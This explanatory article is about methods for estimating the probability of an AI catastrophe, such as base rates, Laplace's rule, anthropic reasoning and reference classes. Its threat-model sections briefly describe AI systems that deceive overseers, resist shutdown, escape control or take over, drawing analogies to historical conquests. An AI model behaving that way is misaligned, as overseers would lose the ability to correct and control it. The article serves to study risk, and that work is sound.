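# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe when the causal mechanism is disputed

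## What is being estimated, and why the mechanism matters

An AI catastrophe is an event or process in which artificial intelligence causes a very large loss of life or a comparable harm. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse or disempowerment of humanity. Many researchers have given a personal probability for the extreme case, often called "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates ranging from effectively zero, from the neural network researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

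Specialists disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Some expect AI systems to escape human control. Others worry more about terrorists using capable AI, or about people gradually becoming unnecessary to the economy. A threat model is an account of who or what would cause the catastrophe, by which steps, and why nobody would stop it. An estimator who does not know which threat model is right can draw on counts of past events, models of how a catastrophe would unfold, and the judgments of experts and forecasters.

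### Frequency and credence

A probability of 5% can describe how often something happens over many repetitions (the frequentist reading) or how strongly someone believes it will happen, which is called a credence (the Bayesian reading). *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of how researchers put numbers on threats to humanity, begins with this distinction. Nobody can observe the frequency of human extinction, so a figure for it is nearly always a credence.

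A credence is still open to argument. Its holder starts from a prior belief and revises it by Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form reads:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% probability and another gives it 50%, and both see a piece of evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The first moves to about 3% and the second to 75%. Ten independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would move both past 99%, and their starting points would hardly matter. With only one or two pieces, the answer depends mostly on the starting point. Beard and colleagues argue that priors carry disproportionate weight in estimates of existential risk in general because evidence is sparse.

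### The event, the horizon and the conditions

The wording of the question can change the answer by a factor of several hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a single panel in May and June 2026 using several versions of the question. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave 70%.

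The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. For 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. "Slow" describes a world where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" one where it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The estimates also depend heavily on the horizon, with 0.08% and 1% for 2030, and 2% and 10% for 2100. Someone quoting this panel could truthfully report 0.08% or 62% as "the experts' estimate of the risk from AI". Combining the conditional figures into a single forecast would also require a probability for each pace of progress.

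Other studies define catastrophe differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if organisations and governments add no further safeguards. These estimates are not directly comparable with the 0.08% by 2030, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in the MIT study, while the Forecasting Research Institute would place it in its much lower category of harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* uses a threshold of 10 million deaths, and 40% of its respondents saw at least a 5%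 chance of that.

Some of the outcomes people fear from AI need not involve deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, meaning a lasting loss of humanity's influence over its own future. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why people scattered across the planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. Disempowerment doesn't require that explanation, because it could happen with everyone alive and materially comfortable. It also has no fixed place in a ranking of outcomes by number of deaths. A sudden extinction would kill at least 10% of humanity, and the death of 10% would include the deaths of at least 50 people, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider extinction more likely than the death of 10%, or the death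 of 10% more likely than the death of 50 people, for the same period. A question about deaths can miss disempowerment, and a P(doom) figure that includes it is a poor guide to how many people would die.

### The main threat models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This requires systems with capabilities that could defeat oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The usual explanation for the propensity is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intended. In a small experiment that showed how it can arise, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent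 ignored it and went to the old spot. In the threat model, this kind of failure occurs in systems that can also deceive their overseers and resist shutdown.

Deliberate misuse requires no such failure, because a system can cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes novices who gain abilities in cybersecurity or biotechnology that they could not have acquired alone. The probability of catastrophe from misuse depends mainly on how many people want to do great harm, how much AI helps them, and how good the defences are.

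In a third account, catastrophe results from ordinary incentives, without a rogue system or an attacker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other systems without any single transformative advance. Firms and governments hand over more and more work and decisions to AI because they expect an advantage from adopting it early. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version, in which AI becomes widely used and displaces people from economically viable jobs until they cannot afford what they need to survive. No single agent is responsible for this outcome. It is also awkward to forecast with a question that needs a date, because no single event marks it.

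Organisational accidents resemble disasters in other industries. Sienicki and Sienicki attribute these accidents to unsafe deployment choices, fragmented responsibility and coordination failures. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took such accidents seriously as a cause of the smaller harm event, which they most often expected to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

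The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against the whole family of alarming scenarios because they regard AI as a "normal technology", which spreads slowly and whose harms society can contain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that misuse is a real danger but point to earlier dangers that society managed. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the response was better patching, safer browsers and rewards for reporting flaws. Software that finds vulnerabilities faster than any human has been freely available for years, and it became a tool of defence. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they are answering, replies that AI has capabilities unknown even to its developers, so the record of earlier technologies is a poor guide. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption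 gives no protection from attackers, who have no organisation to retrain. They also concede that governments have so far done too little to build up defences, which means their optimism about misuse depends on policy that does not yet exist.

### How far specialists disagree

In August 2020, 75 of the 135 researchers approached at AI safety and governance organisations answered a survey on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They assumed that such a catastrophe had occurred and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The scenarios were a takeover by a single hostile system, a failure involving many influence-seeking systems, a slow loss of influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

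Individual replies were much less even than these medians. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. All the respondents already worked on AI risk, so the survey measures disagreement among people concerned about the danger and leaves out those who doubt it altogether.

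More recent work has not settled the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* was partly meant to address a lack of data on which scenarios experts find plausible, and it found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes loss of control as a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous", and attributes the dispute to different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment. When the experts in the MIT study ranked risks by expected severity over five years, the top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information, which span several rival threat models. In July the United Nations panel likewise listed misuse by novices, unreliable control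 over autonomous systems and the concentration of power together.

Researchers also disagree within single threat models. *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticises the mechanism of two of the gradual scenarios, noting that accounts of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, observe that people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

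### What a mechanism adds to an estimate

When an event has happened many times, researchers can estimate its probability without knowing the mechanism. In the 1950s, epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing how often smokers and non-smokers developed the disease. They had thousands of cases, so they could do this before biologists could trace how smoke turns a healthy lung cell into a tumour.

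Before the large particle colliders started up, some people feared that a collision might create something that would destroy the Earth. There was no record of such disasters from which to estimate the probability, so physicists argued from theory. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon with comparable energies for billions of years without destroying either. Beard and colleagues reasonably class the collider estimates as extrapolation from past events, but the extrapolation works only because physics gives grounds for treating cosmic-ray and collider collisions as the same kind of event.

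Nuclear power lies between these cases. Meltdowns are too rare to give a reliable rate, but pumps and valves fail often. Jackson and colleagues describe how engineers in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The engineers could do this because they knew how a reactor works and could specify and bound the ways it can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this condition does not hold for the most advanced AI, which has general-purpose abilities and operates in open-ended surroundings.

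Researchers could estimate the risks of smoking by counting repeated cases, and the risks of colliders by reasoning from an agreed theory. They can do neither for AI catastrophe, so they have to rely on judgment, including about which threat model to believe.

### Putting the disagreement into the calculation

Probability theory has a place for that uncertainty. Let C be the catastrophe, with its threshold and horizon fixed. Let M₁, M₂ and so on stand for the claims that a given threat model correctly describes the main route by which AI could bring C about, and let M₀ be the catch-all, the claim that the main route is something not on the list. Then:

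P(C) = Σ P(Mᵢ) × P(C | Mᵢ) + P(M₀) × P(C | M₀)

The estimate is a sum of products. For each threat model, the probability that the model is right is multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is right, and one more product covers the routes that nobody has described. The view of AI as a normal technology is included in the same way, with a low probability of catastrophe.

The formula is exact only if exactly one of the claims holds. Real threat models can overlap. For example, competition can lead a company to cut safeguards, and their absence can then let a misaligned system escape control. An estimator has to assign such a case to one of the models or give it its own term, because counting it under both would inflate the total. Leaving out the last term assumes that undescribed routes contribute nothing.

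Two people can agree on P(C) without agreeing on any of its parts. One may give a 10% chance to a threat model that makes catastrophe certain, and the other a 50% chance to a model that makes it 20% likely. Both arrive at 10% if they assign zero to every other term, but a discovery that refuted the first model would change the first person's estimate and might not change the second's. The 2020 survey asked respondents to suppose that the catastrophe had happened, so their answers give only each term's share of P(C). Those shares could be the same for someone with a P(C) of 1% and someone with a P(C) of 90%.

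### Counts, models and judgments

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids and supervolcanoes to pandemics and AI, and examined the methods behind them. They judged the methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it expresses and handles what its users do not know. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether its results help with decisions and communicate well. The table sorts some of their ratings by kind of evidence.

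| Evidence | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Models | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Models | Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Judgments | One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Judgments | Averaged surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
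| Judgments | Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A Bayesian network is similar but can also represent causes that depend on each other. Structured elicitation covers procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of the others' reasons before revising their answers. The ratings are the reviewers' own informal assessments, and no method is rated highly on all four criteria.

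Researchers who agree on the mechanism and model it explicitly can still reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on influenza would set off a pandemic. Both are the product of the probability of an infection in the laboratory and the probability that it would spread from there, but the researchers used such different numbers that the results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

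Of the review's 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. Every source on AI was in that group. Beard and colleagues singled out the AI field's unstructured surveys and recommended more careful ways of combining expert opinion. The MIT study has since followed that advice by using the Delphi method.

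## Frequencies of an event that has never happened

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of killing a tenth of humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. Zero is a poor forecast, because the observed frequency of reactor meltdowns was also zero until the first one. When an event has never occurred, statisticians either combine that record with a prior belief to estimate its probability, or calculate how high the probability could be before the absence of events would be surprising.

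### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule of succession in the 18th century while estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule applies to a series of trials, such as years, in which an event has the same unknown probability p each time. It assumes a uniform prior, meaning every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally credible at the start.

The formula follows from a simple picture. Drop a point at random on a line from 0 to 1 and let its position be p. Then drop one more point for each year, and let the event happen in any year whose point lands to the left of p. If n years have passed without the event, p lies to the left of all their points. The event happens next year only if the new point lands further left still, which would make it the leftmost of n + 2 points. Every point is equally likely to be the leftmost, so:

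P(event next year) = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Over the next m years there will be n + m + 1 points in all, and the event happens at least once if the leftmost is one of the m new ones:

P(event within m years) = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Laplace counted 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise again. He added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. His rule suits someone who knows only the count and that both outcomes are possible.

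### The rule of three

We can calculate an upper bound on the yearly probability of an event that has never happened without using a prior. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and reaches 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. That value serves as the upper bound, because any higher probability would have given n years without the event less than a 5% chance.

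*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular disaster. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a given reaction, the upper bound on its frequency is 1 in 500. Drug regulators require the calculation, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect.

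Readers can easily mistake the bound for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that when an analyst combines several such bounds, the result is more pessimistic than the 5% level of each one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when it is used in a later decision. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and putting all available information into the prior. For AI, much of that information consists of arguments about the disputed mechanism.

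### Seventy years without an AI catastrophe

Artificial intelligence got its name at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting from then, 70 years have passed without an AI catastrophe. Laplace's rule therefore gives a probability of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for a catastrophe next year, and 74/145, or about 51%, for at least one in the 74 years to the end of 2100.

Someone could just as well start the count with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, on the grounds that earlier systems could hardly have caused a catastrophe. That leaves four years, and the probability becomes 1/6, or 17%, for next year and 74/79, or 94%, by 2100. Both calculations use the same fact, that no catastrophe has happened yet.

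The choice of prior matters even more. A common alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, which puts extra weight on probabilities close to 0 and 1. Another option is to start with a 50% credence that this kind of catastrophe cannot happen at all, and to spread the other 50% uniformly. The table shows the result of each prior for both start dates.

| Prior | Next year, counting from 1956 | By 2100, counting from 1956 | Next year, counting from ChatGPT | By 2100, counting from ChatGPT |
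|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.4% | 51% | 17% | 94% |
| Jeffreys | 0.7% | 30% | 10% | 77% |
| Half on "impossible", half uniform | 0.02% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 16% |

The last row is so low because the uniform prior makes an early catastrophe likely. Before any data, it gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year and 99% within a century. Under that prior, the chance of 70 years without a catastrophe was only 1 in 71, whereas such a record was certain if a catastrophe is impossible. By Bayes' rule, the credence that a catastrophe is possible drops from 1/2 to 1/72. A sceptic who starts with that credence of 1/2 finds the record very reassuring, but someone who starts with the uniform prior alone still thinks a catastrophe by 2100 is more likely than not.

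Counting months instead of years hardly matters, since the probability by 2100 counted from 1956 stays at 51%. Counting some measure of activity instead of time can change the result a great deal. Suppose developers have released 100 major models so far and will release another 900 by 2100. Laplace's rule then gives 900/1,001, or 90%. The faster AI use grows, the closer this figure comes to 100%, because past use makes up a smaller share of the total. The formula does not determine the reference class, which could be years, models, companies or whole technologies.

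The rule of three avoids the argument over priors but excludes few estimates. After 70 years without a catastrophe, it gives an upper bound of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe over the 74 years to 2100 would be 96%, so the record counts only against estimates higher than that. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release, there are too few years to use the rule of three, and the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53% a year.

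Both methods also assume that the yearly probability stays the same. A computer in 1956 could not have designed a pathogen or run a company's software, so the absence of a catastrophe that year is weak evidence about a year in which AI systems can do such things. Estimates based on past years will be too low if capabilities grow faster than defences, and too high if defences grow faster.

### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

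A long record can be informative even if the event never happened. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival so far to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unidentified ones. Adding up the probabilities of asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards would miss any cause left off the list. Humanity's survival is evidence about all of them, because any of them could have ended it.

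The calculation assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have about a 10% chance of lasting that long if its yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, and about a one in a million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000. If they start from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the "likely" bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

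They then compared the bounds with evidence that does not depend on our species' survival. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Both are consistent with the bounds.

Even the weaker bound limits natural extinction risk between now and 2100 to about 0.5%. The method works here because the record is about 2,700 times as long as the forecast period, whereas the AI record is about as long as its forecast period. The choice of prior also matters less, since Laplace's rule, applied to 200,000 years of survival, gives only 0.04% by 2100, and the Jeffreys prior gives half that.

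None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from AI. The bound holds only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and for nearly all of those 200,000 years there were no computers. Removing the years in which the hazard could not have occurred brings the count back to 70 or 4. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude risks that our ancestors did not face, and they use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how far such a risk could exceed the bound. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, his lower figure would imply a risk of 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times the weaker bound.

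The bound is somewhat useful when a modern condition amplifies an old danger. Someone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also hold that modern life has made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it was. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI, which has no natural level of risk to multiply.

### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers doubt that a history of survival is good evidence even for natural risks. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so every observer sees a history of survival, however dangerous the world is. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) used the title phrase for the catastrophes that observers could not find in their own past, and argued that ignoring these catastrophes leads people to underestimate risk.

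Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive in five of them. That leaves 55 histories with survivors, who find an eruption in their past in only five, or 9%. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier, and for events that nobody could survive, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

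If they are right, the cosmic-ray argument that particle colliders are safe is weaker, because nobody would be here to report a collision that had destroyed the Earth. Ćirković and colleagues preferred a calculation based on the ages of planets. It put the rate of one such disaster, a collapse of the vacuum of space, below one in a billion a year within the volume of the Milky Way.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic and rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 answers the question of what survivors will probably see if the true probability is 50%. An estimator needs the reverse, which is what the true probability probably is, given what survivors see. Suppose that over n periods they find k eruptions, each of which humanity had a probability q of surviving. If the probability of an eruption in each period is p, the probability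 of this history is proportional to

pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor is the chance that none of the k eruptions was fatal. It does not contain p, so it does not affect which values of p fit the evidence best. With a long enough record, the best estimate of p is the observed frequency, k ÷ n, as it would be for a coin. Ćirković and colleagues' general formula has the same structure.

Thomas also explains how the two effects cancel. If survivors know only that they survived, they should already suspect that eruptions are rare. Learning how often eruptions occurred would otherwise push their estimate above the observed frequency, but because they start from a lower estimate, they end up close to that frequency. He compares this with a man who tosses a coin to find its bias while his dog sometimes barks at heads. If the dog stays silent throughout, the man still estimates the bias by counting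 heads.

Thomas answers the remaining objection, that a dead species cannot observe anything, by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's geological record. She faces no danger from Earth's volcanoes and could have seen humanity die out, so she should estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. A human with the same record has essentially the same evidence and should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers who already know the planet's history learn nothing more about the risk by looking at the sky.

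Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this possible bias by assuming that humans need some time after the species appears before they can study their own past. If that transition happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias changes their bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because the few survivors in a very dangerous world would mostly be those who developed quickly, so they would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if the transition takes a nearly fixed time of close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because modern human behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before it spread through Europe and western Asia.

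Thomas thinks that even the small correction is a mistake. Their model takes as given that humans eventually became observers, and so discards the evidence this fact provides about the extinction rate. When he includes that evidence, he gets the original bound. He expects some people to dispute one of his premises, that people should match their credence to a known chance even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Someone who rejects it could still defend a version of the shadow, but would have to explain why ordinary reasoning about coins still works when a toss has distant effects on population size.

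The disagreement matters little for AI. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so its absence from the past 70 years counts as ordinary evidence. Under Thomas's argument, the 70 years also count in full for extinction alone, but they still yield only the 4% bound.

### From small events to large ones

Even if a catastrophe has never happened, smaller events of the same kind may have happened often. Insurers and seismologists use the sizes of common events to estimate how often a very large one should occur. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this method to estimate how probable an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001 had been, given the record of all other attacks.

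They had data on 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by their figure, leaving a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq with about 500 deaths as the largest. They fitted a curve to the "tail" of the distribution, which in their main version meant attacks that killed at least ten people. One curve they tried was a power law, under which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack about 25 times rarer. To allow for chance in the data, they drew thousands of random samples from the list of attacks, refitted the curve to each and averaged the results.

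The power law gave each attack a probability of about 1 in 37,000 of reaching the size of September 11, which implies a 30% chance of at least one that large among 13,274 attacks. When Clauset and Woodard estimated the start of the tail from the data, the figure rose to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Two other curves, which fall faster at the extreme, gave 19% and 11%. Statistical tests could not show which curve was right, but all the curves supported the conclusion that an attack of this size was not a freak event.

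This success depended on having thousands of events, including enough large ones to fit a tail, and on the process remaining stable. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another such attack if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% at 2,000 and 64–94% at 10,000. The yearly count had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%, which gave them some reason to trust the shape of the curve even as the number of attacks changed.

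This method also works only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. The New York attack was between five and six times as deadly as the next largest, so the extrapolation was short. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended the same power law to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but he advises against taking the number seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers roughly seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the result at least a thousand times smaller. Even in a much shorter extrapolation, the result can depend mainly on the choice of curve. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who compared his own estimate for extreme geomagnetic storms with another and could only place the probability "somewhere between vanishingly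 unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Knowing the mechanism could narrow the choice of curve. In a *Rejoinder* (2013) to statisticians who had proposed other curves, Clauset and Woodard argued that the power law deserved some priority because it was the only one with published explanations of how terrorism might produce it. Without such explanations, they wrote, there is little theoretical reason to prefer one curve to another.

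titotal points out that there are too few recorded deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the ones people fear. Whether a large catastrophe would be a bigger version of a small one also depends on the threat model. For misuse it might be, since an attack that kills a million people could come from the same kind of group, using the same kind of method, as one that kills ten. But a system would have to defeat every attempt to stop it to escape human control permanently, so even a thousand failures that operators corrected within the hour may be almost no help in estimating how often an escape would succeed.

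## Choosing what to count: incidents, near misses, technologies and species

An insurer's estimate of a driver's chance of having an accident next year depends on whom it compares her with. It could use everyone in her city, people her age or people with the same model of car, and each group has its own accident rate. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and the rate within it a base rate. The driver belongs to all three groups, and the records don't show which rate applies to her. Describing her in more detail doesn't solve this, because a group that matches her in every respect has only one member and no record. This is the reference class problem, and it is severe for anyone who wants a base rate for AI catastrophe.

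### Why credences do not escape the problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, including those that treat a probability as a person's credence. If people may hold any consistent credences they like, they avoid the problem, but it is then unclear why their credences should guide anyone's decisions. Requiring credences to fit the evidence brings the problem back, because specifying which evidence counts again involves choosing a class. Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on a description. The driver has one probability given her city and another given her age, and there is no further "real" one to find. He concedes that she still has to decide which to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise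 holds that calling a probability a credence leaves open which objective considerations should constrain it.

An insurer with a million customers can check which way of grouping them best predicted accidents. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case, which is what an AI catastrophe would be.

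Political forecasters also have few cases, but they still use reference classes. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and reply that extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, but they accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight.

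### Species, technologies, conquests and accidents

The comparison between species is the most alarming. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem, because gorillas' survival now depends on a more intelligent species and humans could end up in the same position relative to AI. The base rate depends on which species are counted. Several other kinds of human, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, lived at the same time as early *Homo sapiens*, and all are now extinct. The other great apes have all survived, though every species is endangered. About 80 of roughly 6,000 mammal species have died out since 1500, which is a little over 1% but still about 15 times as many as the highest natural rate cited by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would predict.

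The comparison with gorillas and humans assumes that AI systems would form an independent population with its own aims and would compete with people for the same resources. The comparison is much weaker if developers keep the power to design AI systems, test them and decide which ones to copy, because gorillas had no such power over humans.

Sceptics more often compare AI with technologies that people once feared would end the world. Physicists building the first atomic bomb checked whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and later fears concerned genetic engineering, particle colliders and self-replicating nanomachines. None has ended the world, so the estimated risk from the next feared technology depends on how many are listed. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 chance of catastrophe for a list of ten and 1 in 102 for a list of a hundred. Some entries are also doubtful. Nuclear weapons still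 exist, so their record is incomplete. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 and agreed on safeguards the following year, so the good record of genetic engineering is partly due to people taking the fear seriously.

Anyone who uses this class assumes that AI is a tool whose users can correct it before the harm becomes irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to derive a probability from any class, but they in effect choose this one by calling AI a "normal technology".

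The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean as precedents for AI takeover. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Kokotajlo argues that a moderate advantage in technology and experience can be enough to take over a much larger society. His cases can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed, because he chose them for their outcome. A full list would include failures such as Italy's defeat by Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896. Conquered peoples have also usually survived, though often after terrible losses and without control of their own affairs, so the precedents are better evidence for disempowerment, or the death of a large share of humanity, than for extinction. Applying them to AI also requires assuming that AI systems would act as one side with a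 shared aim, and that they would find substitutes for the smallpox and the tens of thousands of local allies that helped the Spanish.

Engineers and safety researchers tend to use industrial accidents as the reference class. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave no time to intervene. There have been many industrial disasters, but none on a global scale. The gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984 killed thousands of people, and the collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 killed tens of thousands, while a tenth of humanity would be about 800 million. This class implies that fatal AI accidents are close to certain and global ones very unlikely. However, it assumes that an accident stays roughly where it starts and ends when the gas or water runs out, whereas software can run in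 many places at once.

| Reference class | What the record suggests | Assumed likeness | Threat model it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Extinction in 0% to 100% of cases, depending on the species included | AI is an independent competitor | Loss of control |
| Feared technologies | No global catastrophe so far | AI is a tool that people can correct | AI as a normal technology |
| Conquests | Takeover is possible, extinction less likely | AI systems act as one side | Loss of control, ending in disempowerment |
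| Industrial accidents | Many disasters, none global | Failures stay local | Organisational accidents |

Choosing a reference class also means choosing a threat model, often without arguing for it. None of the four classes fits deliberate misuse; terrorist attacks would be a closer match. The nearest precedent for gradual disempowerment may be the working horse. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after farmers and hauliers had switched to engines.

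An estimator who averages the classes still has to choose how much weight to give each one. Suppose the species comparison implies a 50% risk and gets a weight of 10%, while the technology comparison implies a 1% risk and gets a weight of 90%. The average is 5.9%. Adding enough harmless technologies to the list to cut the 1% to zero would lower the average only to 5%, but raising the weight on species from 10% to 30% would lift it to about 16%. In this example the weights matter far more than the counts, and the weight on species reflects how likely the estimator thinks AI is to behave like a rival species.

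### What the incident databases contain

People can also count AI incidents themselves, which requires no analogy. The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of media reports whose entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Atherton's later counts are 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 for May to July 2026. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, found that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total.

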